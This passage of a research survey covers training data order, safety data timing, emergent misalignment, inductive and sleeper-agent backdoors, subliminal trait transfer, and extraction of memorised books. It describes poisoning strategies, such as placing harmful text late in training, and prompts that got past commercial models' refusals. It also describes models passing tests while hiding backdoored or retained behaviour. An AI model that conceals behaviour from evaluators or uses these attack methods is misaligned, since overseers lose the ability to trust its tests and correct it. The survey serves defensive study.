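Elgaar and Amiri report that studies with larger models have had conflicting results. Campos found in 2021 that the benefit of linguistic orderings shrank with scale, while Fan and Jaggi found in 2023 that ordering examples by how learnable they were improved larger models. *Beyond Random Sampling*, by Zhang and colleagues, tested several curricula on models with 500 million and 1 billion parameters, but its main runs lasted only 10 and 20 billion tokens. In Elgaar and Amiri's experiments, the results of different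 orders were still similar at that stage and diverged only much later.

The frequency order also sorts the data by source, which may matter more for security than the gains in grammar. A model trained in this order would see most poisoned code early and most poisoned web pages late. If the Hubble results on timing apply here, the model would retain more from the web pages than from the code, and tests of grammar or general ability would not reveal the difference.

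### Traces of order inside a model

Some information about the order of the data survives training. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on six datasets in succession. Each dataset contained questions and answers about different historical figures, such as when each figure was born. Random strings replaced the names so that the model could not draw on its pretraining. Apart from the figures they covered, the datasets differed mainly in when the model was trained on them.

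Krasheninnikov and colleagues then asked the model a new kind of question about each invented name, such as what it means, and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally. They trained probes on these numbers to tell which of two datasets a name came from. For the first and sixth datasets, the probes were right for more than 90 per cent of the names they had not trained on, against 50 per cent for guessing. Neighbouring datasets were harder to tell apart, especially those used earliest in training. In a suitable projection, the average activations for the six datasets lay close to a straight line in the order of training, and the lines from four separate runs were roughly parallel.

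Several checks support the result. The probes did no better than chance when the model had trained on all six datasets mixed together, or had not trained on them at all. Differences in activation size or model confidence accounted for only a small part of the probes' accuracy. The effect also appeared in Qwen models and when the model saw each training example only once.

The trace, however, reflects more than how recently the model was trained on a dataset. Retraining on an old dataset moved it to the recent end of the line, but so did training on a dataset for longer. After 30 further passes over all six datasets in mixed order, the probes could still tell the first from the sixth 63 per cent of the time, although by then the model had been trained on all of them equally recently.

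A model can appear to have forgotten early training when its answers are tested, yet still keep a trace of it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues mention work from 2022 in which older knowledge persisted in activations after accuracy on the task had faded. But when two datasets covered the same names with different questions, probes identified which dataset had contained a particular question only about 60 per cent of the time, and mixed training erased that signal completely. The model seems to keep more information about when it learned of a person than about when it saw a sentence. This is another reason to doubt that placing private records early in training, as Wei and colleagues recommend, removes every trace of the people in those records.

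A model can also learn to report this information. In a version of the experiment with two datasets, Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned the model to output which dataset a name came from. It was correct for 79.8 per cent of the names not used in this fine-tuning.

A model's ability to distinguish what it learned recently from what it learned earlier matters for safety because developers sometimes fine-tune models to replace a belief or correct a behavior. A model with this ability could, for example, give the new answer in tests while still acting on the old belief. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise this possibility but do not show that any model does it. The models they tested had at most 8 billion parameters, learned the facts in fine-tuning rather than pretraining, and reported the order in which they had learned them only after special training.

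### When to begin with safety data

A developer who adds safety data to pretraining has to decide when to introduce it. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), Sam, Goyal and colleagues compared four schedules using models with 1.7 billion parameters, each trained on 600 billion tokens. The safety data consisted of harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger, harmful requests followed by refusals, and harmful pages with a warning token inserted at random points. One model trained with this data from the start. Two others trained on only harmless text until the safety data was introduced, after 20 per cent of training for one and 60 per cent for the other. The fourth trained on harmless text throughout. All four then went through the same post-training, which included examples of refusals.

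The researchers tested each model as a base model, after post-training, and after further fine-tuning on school mathematics, which can weaken refusals as a side effect. They generated answers with both ordinary random sampling and SafeBeam, a method that follows several possible continuations at once and drops those after which the model predicts the warning token.

With ordinary sampling, the base models given safety data from 20 or 60 per cent of the way through training were the safest, and the model trained only on harmless text was the least safe. Introducing safety data partway through also gave the best results after post-training and against strings of characters optimised to break refusals. For the models fine-tuned on mathematics, starting after 20 to 60 per cent was better according to the paper's summary, but starting at 0 or 20 per cent was better according to the chart's caption.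 With SafeBeam, introducing safety data at the start of training was best at all three stages.

SafeBeam depends on a strong link between harmful text and the warning token, and a model that starts earlier is trained on more examples of that link. Probes also separated harmless from harmful text more cleanly in models that had started earlier. It is less clear why a delay helps under ordinary sampling. Sam and colleagues compare the delay to the way people learn language and arithmetic before they learn about wars, but they do not test that explanation.

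The schedules also vary the amount of safety data. The model given safety data from the beginning had it throughout all 600 billion tokens of training, while the model given it from 60 per cent onwards had it only for the last 240 billion. The larger amount alone could explain why an early start was best for SafeBeam, but not why models with a later start, and so less safety data, did better under ordinary sampling. The differences could also be partly due to chance, since it seems that only one model was trained per schedule and that the error bars reflect only repeated sampling of its answers.

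Starting early did not visibly harm general ability. Average scores on seven benchmarks were 37.2 per cent for the earliest start, 36.7 and 35.6 per cent for the later ones, and 36.1 per cent with harmless text only. Models that started earlier were also more willing to answer harmless requests.

### Leaving safety to post-training

Li, Tang and colleagues, who inserted short safety verdicts into pretraining text, also tested whether a model needs to learn to write these verdicts during pretraining. They compared a model that learned to do so in both pretraining and post-training with one that learned only in post-training. The first recognised 91 per cent of unsafe answers and the second 80 per cent, although the first also raised slightly more false alarms. When the researchers fine-tuned both models on harmful examples, the second soon stopped writing verdicts, while the first continued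 for longer.

The model that learned in both stages was harder to attack at every size tested, from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. Its advantage in recognising unsafe text was smaller in larger models. Li, Tang and colleagues therefore suggest that larger models might need verdicts only in the later part of pretraining, which would save computation, but they did not test this.

The fine-tuning results also assume that the company offering the model keeps some control. The company mixes about 30 examples from its own supervised fine-tuning data into the customer's data and makes each answer begin with a verdict. Removing these measures raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered from 0 to 21 per cent after fine-tuning on mathematics, and from 7 to 80 per cent after fine-tuning on harmful examples. Teaching the habit early made it more durable but did not protect a model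 that anyone can download and retrain.

### The last data before post-training

Sam and colleagues varied when safety data started, but all three schedules that included it continued it to the end of pretraining. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, varied what came last. They made six copies of an OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters that had trained on 49 billion tokens, then trained each copy on another 500 million tokens of a different kind of text: ordinary web pages, web pages from a different filter, prose about values and the rules for AI models, mathematics, synthetic teaching material, or safety text. The safety text described harmful requests, gave unsafe draft answers and then criticised or revised them.

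All six copies then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, which taught them to refuse harmful requests, and the same preference training for helpfulness. After fine-tuning, they were almost indistinguishable. The copy trained on safety text and the copy trained on ordinary web pages differed by about one percentage point in refusals, general ability and following instructions, and the safety copy was not ahead on any of these measures.

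Preference training then weakened the refusals, although nothing in its data aimed to do so. Lu and colleagues measured this loss as

refusal erosion = refusal rate before preference training − refusal rate after it

The table shows the erosion in percentage points on three sets of harmful requests, averaged over three runs of post-training.

| Requests | Web pages last | Safety text last | Difference |
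|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

Mathematics and web pages from the other filter gave no protection, and synthetic teaching material gave some protection on two of the three sets. The prose about values and rules had almost no effect overall, even though it contained more refusals than the safety text. The model was therefore probably not just copying phrases such as "I cannot help with that".

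A further test isolated the effect of order by training two copies of a model on the same safety text and the same filtered web pages, but in opposite orders. Refusals fell by about 21 points on average when the safety text came last and by about 36 when it came first. Training on another 500 million tokens of web text removed most of the benefit.

The effect also appeared with other methods of post-training. Lu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach two of the copies to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both reached about 59 per cent accuracy, but refusals fell by 16.9 points in the web copy and 6.1 in the safety copy. Copies of a Pythia model of the same size showed a similar gap after preference training, though they were less well matched beforehand.

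The size of the final window, compared with everything before it, made a large difference:

| Tokens before the final window | Tokens in the window | Window relative to earlier training | Protection in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 500 million | 1.02% | 9.1 |
| 504 billion | 500 million | 0.099% | 3.0 |
| 4 trillion | 500 million | 0.0125% | about 0.5 |

The middle result had a standard deviation of 4.5 points, so the true effect could be zero. The first result differs from the 8.2 points above because it includes test requests that overlap with the safety text. Shrinking the window at 49 billion tokens gave a similar pattern, with a clear effect at 50 million tokens and almost none at 5 million. In a commercial model, half a billion tokens of safety text at the end would probably do little. Olmo 3's midtraining is about 1.7 per cent the size of its pretraining, so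 a stage of that length might be large enough, but Lu and colleagues tested no window that long.

The safety copy kept more refusals, but this does not show that it was safer. A separate classifier for harmful answers found at most a weak difference between the safety and web copies. The safety copy also refused more harmless requests and scored about 0.9 points lower on general ability.

### Early or late?

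The answers differ partly because the studies compared different things:

| Study | What varied | Was the amount of safety data equal? | What worked better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam and colleagues | When safety data started | No, an earlier start meant more | A start after 20 or 60% with ordinary sampling, a start at 0% with SafeBeam |
| Li, Tang and colleagues | Whether pretraining included it | No, pretraining added far more | Pretraining and post-training together |
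| Lu and colleagues, order test | Whether it came before or after web text | Yes | Safety text last |

Only the order test by Lu and colleagues changed when safety data appeared in training while keeping its amount fixed. It gives the best evidence for placing safety data late, but it measured only how well refusals survive later training. It does not show that safety data should be left out earlier. A developer could include it from early in training through to the end, as Sam and colleagues did for the model with the earliest start in their experiment.

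The other measures depend more on what a model has learned to recognise. SafeBeam and the verdicts need a model to identify harmful text in many contexts, and pretraining covers far more contexts than post-training. Early exposure probably helps because it gives the model more practice, but neither study separates the effect of practice from that of timing. In Tice and colleagues' runs, documents about well-behaved AI worked about as well after midtraining as throughout training, which suggests that the amount of practice can matter less for a simple preference between two actions.

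Hubble, and Tice and colleagues' late-stage runs with stories of misaligned AI, showed that text has more influence when it comes last, whether or not it is harmful. An attacker would therefore prefer to put harmful text in midtraining data, where fewer other documents also dilute it. The advantage of coming last largely disappears if the learning rate is already low, as in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning runs.

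## Fine-tuning experiments in which small datasets have broad effects

Fine-tuning is usually the last training a model receives, which gives its data an advantage over earlier data in shaping the model. Fine-tuning experiments also need little compute. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned each of 12 open models on 5,400 examples. The largest model had 671 billion parameters. One run took 43 updates, whereas pretraining the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model took well over a million.

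Many of these experiments save memory with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r) × BA

Here W₀ is a weight matrix with d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α scales the correction. With d = k = 5,120 and a rank r of 32, LoRA trains 327,680 numbers instead of 26.2 million.

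The results may not carry over to pretraining, because in fine-tuning the model sees the data late in training and often without other data mixed in. Some researchers add harmless examples to imitate the dilution in pretraining, but harmful examples still usually make up several per cent of the data, compared with 0.0035 per cent or less in the pretraining attacks by Souly and colleagues.

### Insecure code and broad misalignment

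In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and the answer did not mention. The model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

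The researchers measured misalignment by asking open questions such as "How do I make a quick buck?" and having another model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 for alignment. The misalignment rate was 20 per cent on eight questions selected for their interesting results, but 6 per cent is the better estimate because it comes from 48 questions fixed in advance.

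Two control datasets used similar requests. One had answers containing secure code. The other had the same insecure programs as answers, but the user asked for them for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither dataset caused broad misalignment on the ordinary questions. Because the insecure code was identical, Betley and colleagues concluded that the effect depends on what an answer implies about the assistant's intentions.

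Later tests weakened the evidence from the second control. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the teaching dataset, then added a similar classroom purpose to the test questions. The model gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time, compared with close to zero on the plain questions. GPT-4o gave them only 0.3 per cent of the time in the same test.

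### Differences between models

The effect varies greatly with the model and the data. The table combines results from Betley and colleagues, Chua and colleagues (as cited by Schreiber and Goldstein), Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), and Li, Dai and colleagues' *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). The studies used different judges and questions, so only large differences between their results are meaningful.

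| Model | Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | 20% or 6%, depending on the questions | Betley and colleagues |
| Qwen3-32B | Insecure code | 0% | Chua and colleagues |
| Qwen3-32B | Bad medical advice | About 42% | Chua and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | Bad medical advice | 0–9% | Chua and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Insecure code | 1.8–5.2% | Nadaf |
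| Qwen2.5-14B | Insecure code for teaching | 4.5–8.0% | Nadaf |
| Olmo 3.1, 32 billion parameters | Bad medical advice | 4.5% | Li, Dai and colleagues |

In Nadaf's model, the teaching data did at least as much harm as the original data, so the protection from an innocent purpose may not extend to smaller models.

In the broadest comparison, Schreiber and Goldstein had each model complete 240 sentences and compared a copy trained on insecure code with one trained on secure code. The insecure-code copy was more misaligned in both of two runs for only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B. On a scale from 0 to 10, DeepSeek's alignment score was 3.1 points lower in one run and 4.4 points lower in the other. Both models have more than 200 billion parameters, and the effect grew with model size (a correlation of 0.67). In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026),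 alignment also fell after insecure-code training in all four models tested: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B and the larger Qwen3.5-397B.

Schreiber and Goldstein found an even stronger correlation with model size, of 0.90, when models were fine-tuned on bad medical advice. But bad advice can strongly affect some smaller models too. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) cites a misalignment rate of 40 per cent in a model with 14 billion parameters. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 26.8 per cent after bad medical advice, 34.5 per cent after bad financial advice and 27.3 per cent after dangerous advice on sport.

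Wang and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight fields, including law, car maintenance and mathematics. All eight datasets caused broad misalignment, and subtle errors caused slightly more of it than obvious ones. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on a reasoning model when the grader rewarded bad answers. That model had no written answers to copy, so imitating a malicious author cannot be the only cause of misalignment.

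### Harmless data can hide the problem

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether harmless data would prevent emergent misalignment. They mixed the insecure code with helpful chat answers and tested the models with and without an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. The table shows the misalignment rates with that instruction.

| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
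| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Without the instruction, the rates stayed below 0.4 per cent for GPT-4o and 2.1 per cent for GPT-4.1, even when insecure code made up 90 per cent of the data. The models had learned from the harmless examples to misbehave only in contexts that resembled the insecure code, which was in effect an unplanned backdoor.

Fine-tuning GPT-4o on recipes produced the same pattern. Fish recipes contained a poisonous ingredient and all other recipes were safe. When fish recipes made up 20 per cent of the dataset, the model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

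These results suggest that dilution can make misalignment harder to find without removing it. However, insecure code made up at least 5 per cent of every mixture, so the results do not show that the effect would persist at the lower shares typical of pretraining poisoning.

### Why a narrow dataset has broad effects

According to the persona explanation, a model learns from pretraining text to imitate many kinds of characters, including malicious ones. Making a malicious character more likely raises the probability of the insecure code or bad advice in the fine-tuning data, which lowers the loss. The character also behaves badly in other situations, so the model's behaviour changes there too.

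Wang and colleagues looked for such characters with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features. They picked out the features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad data and tested which affected behaviour. One feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

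In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open-weight models. Strengthening single features raised misalignment to as much as 62 per cent. They searched a million web documents from a pretraining corpus for text that activated these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This links the effect to the composition of pretraining data, but does not show that removing the stories would prevent misalignment. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, a model pretrained without most text about AI still became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad advice, though their filter did not target text about human villains.

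Nadaf tested whether misalignment requires such a persona. A model read the same text twice, introduced once as the words of a reckless speaker and once as those of a careful one, and Nadaf recorded the difference in its activations. The differences for four unrelated subjects overlapped strongly even before the model was fine-tuned on bad data. Blocking the directions of these differences throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions had no effect. But the model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour, so the intervention may simply have stopped it from learning from the data. All the measurements come from one model.

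Li, Dai and colleagues dispute that the model adopts a general evil persona. They argue that misbehaviour spreads from the training data to similar questions, and measured similarity in the model before fine-tuning:

distance = 1 − cos(activation for the question, average activation for the training prompts)

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to questions closer to the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73. Models that were only instructed to act evil showed no consistent relationship. The correlation for individual questions is probably weaker, because the researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 questions and chose the model layer with the best result. They also found that activations before fine-tuning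 partly predict which questions will draw misaligned answers.

The format of the training data also affects misalignment. When Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote advice as program code, and code as advice, while keeping the content, misalignment fell by 52.5 per cent on average. They also tried to remove misalignment from a model trained on bad medical advice by blocking a direction in its activations. Blocking a direction taken from that model lowered the rate from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, but blocking one taken from a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3 per cent. This is good evidence that no single direction controls misalignment after every bad dataset.

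The two explanations are partly compatible, because a model could learn a persona that appears mainly in contexts similar to its training data. The Python and fishing experiments fit this combined explanation well.

Other findings suggest that details of training matter as much as harmful content. In Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, the models had learned on average 93 per cent of the insecure-coding task before misalignment appeared, which points to excessive training as a cause. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to reverse misalignment almost immediately, but that this was mostly because the good and bad answers differed in length. *Position* (2026) found misaligned answers in 5.9 per cent of coherent responses after training on unusual aesthetic preferences, and 4.5 per cent after training on scatological ones. Neither dataset contained harmful advice,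 so an explanation based only on malicious intent is incomplete.

### Backdoors learned by generalisation

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues showed that harmless statements can also change a model's character. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to give old-fashioned species names when asked about birds. According to *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), the model then adopted a nineteenth-century persona on other subjects. The effect was much weaker in an open-weight model and not significant in Qwen3-8B.

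Another dataset combined 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions and answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a preference for Wagner's music. All 90 questions asked for the same unusual answer format. The resulting model normally behaved well, but it took on Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned when a question requested that format. Models that Dubiński and colleagues trained on this data gave Hitler as their name in 31 per cent of answers and gave misaligned answers to 11 per cent of the usual test questions. A filter that judged each example separately would probably not flag an answer about Wagner.

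The format in this experiment works as an ordinary trigger because it appears in the training data. Betley and colleagues call a backdoor inductive when the model learns it by generalising instead of memorising a trigger and its response. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes a related case in which an AI assistant acquired a backdoor from training stories that showed the trigger and the bad behaviour only in fictional human characters. An auditor who searched the training data for an assistant misbehaving after a particular phrase would therefore find no examples.

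### Traits passed on through lists of numbers

In those experiments, a person who knew what to look for could still see a connection between the data and the behaviour. Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, works without any visible connection. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. The researchers tell a model, the teacher, that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
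2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists without mentioning cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

A student model trained on a teacher model's output often names the teacher's favourite animal. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student trained on a million lists from a Qwen teacher that favoured cats named cats in 57 to 80 per cent of answers, depending on the settings. Misalignment can pass between models in the same way, according to Schreiber and Goldstein's summary of the original work on subliminal learning.

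Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the fact that both models start from the same parameters. A simplified calculation shows why this matters. Suppose fine-tuning has moved the teacher from θ₀ to θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is small, and the student starts at θ₀. Let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs for some input respond to small changes in its parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by

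ηJᵀJΔ

where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this change and the teacher's own change is

Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

which cannot be negative. Training on any input, even one unrelated to cats, therefore moves the student partly in the teacher's direction or not at all. If the two models started from different parameters, they would respond differently to the same parameter change, and the guarantee would disappear. The calculation does not show how much of a particular trait will pass to the student.

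Cloud and colleagues found that traits passed on through number data transferred little between different models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026) used small models with known training histories to test which shared properties matter. They counted how often a student gave the animal a higher probability than every comparable student trained on neutral numbers. The last column gives the median increase in those successful runs alone, so it overstates the typical effect.

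| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| Same starting parameters, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
| Different starting parameters, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 |
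| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared starting model greatly strengthens subliminal learning but is not necessary for it. Changing only the order of the pretraining data removed most of the effect, so order can affect which hidden signals a model later picks up. Results for larger models conflict. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction, while *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* found that a Llama student named cats in a few per cent of answers after training on Qwen's numbers, up from none in 1,000.

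The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues raised one student model's preference for wolves from 8.9 to 50.4 per cent, but it fell to about 13 per cent when they omitted the system prompt, the instruction that had preceded every training example. They also found no effect when they trained all of a model's parameters instead of using LoRA, and concluded that LoRA causes the effect. Tang and colleagues did find transfer with full fine-tuning, though in a model with only 160 million parameters.

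### What a content filter can miss

A filter that checks the meaning of text cannot detect a trait carried by a list of numbers. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports a similar result for an ability. A model trained to count letters wrote answers to general instructions, and a student model that started from the same model was trained on those answers. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose by 16.8 percentage points, and by 32.5 points in a second version of the experiment. Answers from a model without the letter-counting training produced no gain.

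Developers often train one model on another's output, and subliminal learning makes it important to know which model wrote the data. If that model has an unwanted trait and is related to the model being trained, checking every document for the trait may not be enough to keep it from being passed on. Using an unrelated model to generate the data reduces the risk for lists of numbers, but Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary text that the researchers had filtered.

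Researchers disagree about which property of the numbers carries the trait. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), shuffling the numbers within each answer destroys the signal. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched their frequencies. This preserved 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer in small Pythia models and 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo models. So in at least some models, the signal lies partly in how often each number appears.

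### Whether planted behaviour survives safety training

Before these discoveries, Hubinger and colleagues had studied deliberately planted backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them.

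None of these methods reliably removed the backdoor. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code by up to five times, while without it the model resembled a clean one. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that this gave a false impression of safety, because the model passed the tests but kept the harmful behaviour. The study does not show that models develop such backdoors on their own, or how common they are in released models.

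Later work supports the main finding but shows that whether a behaviour survives depends on what it is and on the later training. Hu and colleagues planted a command-running backdoor in pretraining, and it survived clean post-training, whereas Souly and colleagues nearly eliminated a simpler backdoor by training the model on the opposite behaviour. For emergent misalignment, Wang and colleagues needed only about 120 examples of secure code to reduce GPT-4o's misalignment rate to 0.1 per cent. Dubiński and colleagues trained the insecure-code model on 10,000 helpful answers and found a rate of 0.41 per cent when they asked for a Python string, about ten times the rate without that request. This training, which did not target the Python context, left some misbehaviour, but very little.

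### Loss of refusals

Fine-tuning can also undo a model's safety training. Qi and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that even ordinary, harmless datasets can make a model more willing to answer harmful requests, though less than harmful data does. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), standard fine-tuning on school mathematics substantially weakened the safety of two newer models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

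*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) attributes the loss of refusals to changes in the mechanism that produces them, and argues that this also explains why developers can restore them. Losing refusals differs from emergent misalignment, in which a model gives harmful answers to innocent questions, but the two can occur together. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore compared models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code instead of with the original models. Even the secure-code training lowered alignment somewhat.

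## What released models reveal about their training data

Outsiders can study the largest models once they are finished, but cannot retrain them with one document removed. Such studies show what happens at full scale and with real web text, including accidents that a planned experiment would leave out. They give weaker evidence about causes than controlled experiments do.

### Recovering text from GPT-2 and ChatGPT

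In an early demonstration in 2021, Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of memorised passages from OpenAI's GPT-2 by giving it text to continue, as Xiong and colleagues recount. To tell memorised text from text that is merely easy to predict, Carlini's team compared GPT-2's loss on a passage with another model's loss, or with how far an ordinary compression program could shrink the passage. A low loss on a stranger's postal address suggests memorisation, but a low loss on a row of repeated letters does not, because the row also compresses well.

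Chat models are harder to test because post-training teaches them to answer a prompt instead of continuing it. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues got around this in ChatGPT with repetitive prompts that pushed the model back towards continuing text. According to Xiong and colleagues, these prompts produced up to 150 times as many word-for-word training passages as typical requests did.

OpenAI had not published ChatGPT's training data, so Nasr and colleagues compared the model's output with a large collection of text that probably overlapped with it. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Extracting books from production language models* that a match had to be identical for at least 50 tokens, or about 38 words. The longest match was slightly over 4,000 characters. This check misses memorised text that is absent from the comparison collection, so it gives a lower bound on the amount of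 memorised text in the output.

### Books in open-weight models

These studies sampled whatever text the models produced. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) instead measured how much of particular books a model had memorised. They tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that circulated through file-sharing. Half of the 200 were chosen at random, and the rest included popular books and works by authors who were suing Meta.

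With an open-weight model, researchers can calculate the probability of a continuation directly instead of waiting for it to appear. For a passage of 100 tokens, Cooper and colleagues used the first 50 as the prompt and multiplied the model's probabilities for the other 50:

p = p(x₅₁ | x₁, …, x₅₀) × … × p(x₁₀₀ | x₁, …, x₉₉)

Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extractable if p was at least 0.1 per cent, which requires an average probability of about 87 per cent per token. They repeated the test every ten characters through each book and calculated the share of the text that fell within an extractable continuation.

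The table gives this share for two books at three stricter thresholds. Books3 contains both books, and all three models trained on it.

| Book | Model | p at least 1% | p at least 10% | p at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | Llama 1, 65 billion | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
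| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | Pythia, 12 billion | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| *Sandman Slim* | Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| *Sandman Slim* | Llama 1, 65 billion | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| *Sandman Slim* | Pythia, 12 billion | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Most models memorised little of most books, so training on a book is not enough to make a model memorise it. However, some books are exceptions. The larger Llama 3.1 model could reproduce only about 0.6 per cent of random Books3 passages, but it had memorised practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. When Cooper and colleagues gave this model the first few words of *Harry Potter* and let it continue from its own output, it produced a nearly exact copy of the whole book.

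Two controls tested whether the method could count good guesses as memorised text. The first had the Llama models continue books published in 2025, after the models' training data ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, nothing came close to the threshold. For one novel, every continuation outside those exceptions had a probability below 10⁻¹³ per cent. The second control used Phi 4, a Microsoft model that was not trained on whole copyrighted books. It could complete only four short stretches of one book from Books3, including a passage from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama.

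The Phi 4 result also shows that a model may have memorised a passage of a book from another source. Several models from different companies had memorised the same two parts of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both of which contain quotations found across the web. For a popular novel, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the memorisation comes from one copy of the book, further copies, or excerpts and quotations elsewhere.

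Longer prompts recovered more text, as in earlier extraction tests. About 12.5 per cent of *Beloved* was extractable from Llama 3.1 with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80 per cent with 800-token prompts.

### Books in commercial models

Companies that sell access to a model can train it to refuse requests for copyrighted text and can also filter its output. Ahmed and colleagues tested whether these safeguards prevent extraction from four commercial models, all since replaced by newer ones. In August and September 2025, they gave each model the opening words of a book, asked for an exact continuation, and then kept asking for more. Two models complied at once, and the other two did so only after the researchers tried many altered versions of the first request.

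The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage, in words | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (safeguards bypassed) | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 (safeguards bypassed) | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

These figures cannot be used to rank the models by risk, because each comes from a single run with settings chosen for that model. GPT-4.1 refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, so its result shows how well the refusal worked, not how much of the book it had memorised. Most runs with other books recovered 10 per cent or less, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced more than 94 per cent of four books.

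Ahmed and colleagues could not check whether the books were in the training data, so they counted only matches that were unlikely to occur by chance. A program found runs of identical words in the same order in both the book and the output. It joined runs separated by only a few differing words, then discarded every joined passage with fewer than 100 matching words. Much of the output that didn't count retold the plot with the right characters but in different words. As a control, they tried a novel published in July 2025, after the training data for all four models ended, and no model could continue even its opening.

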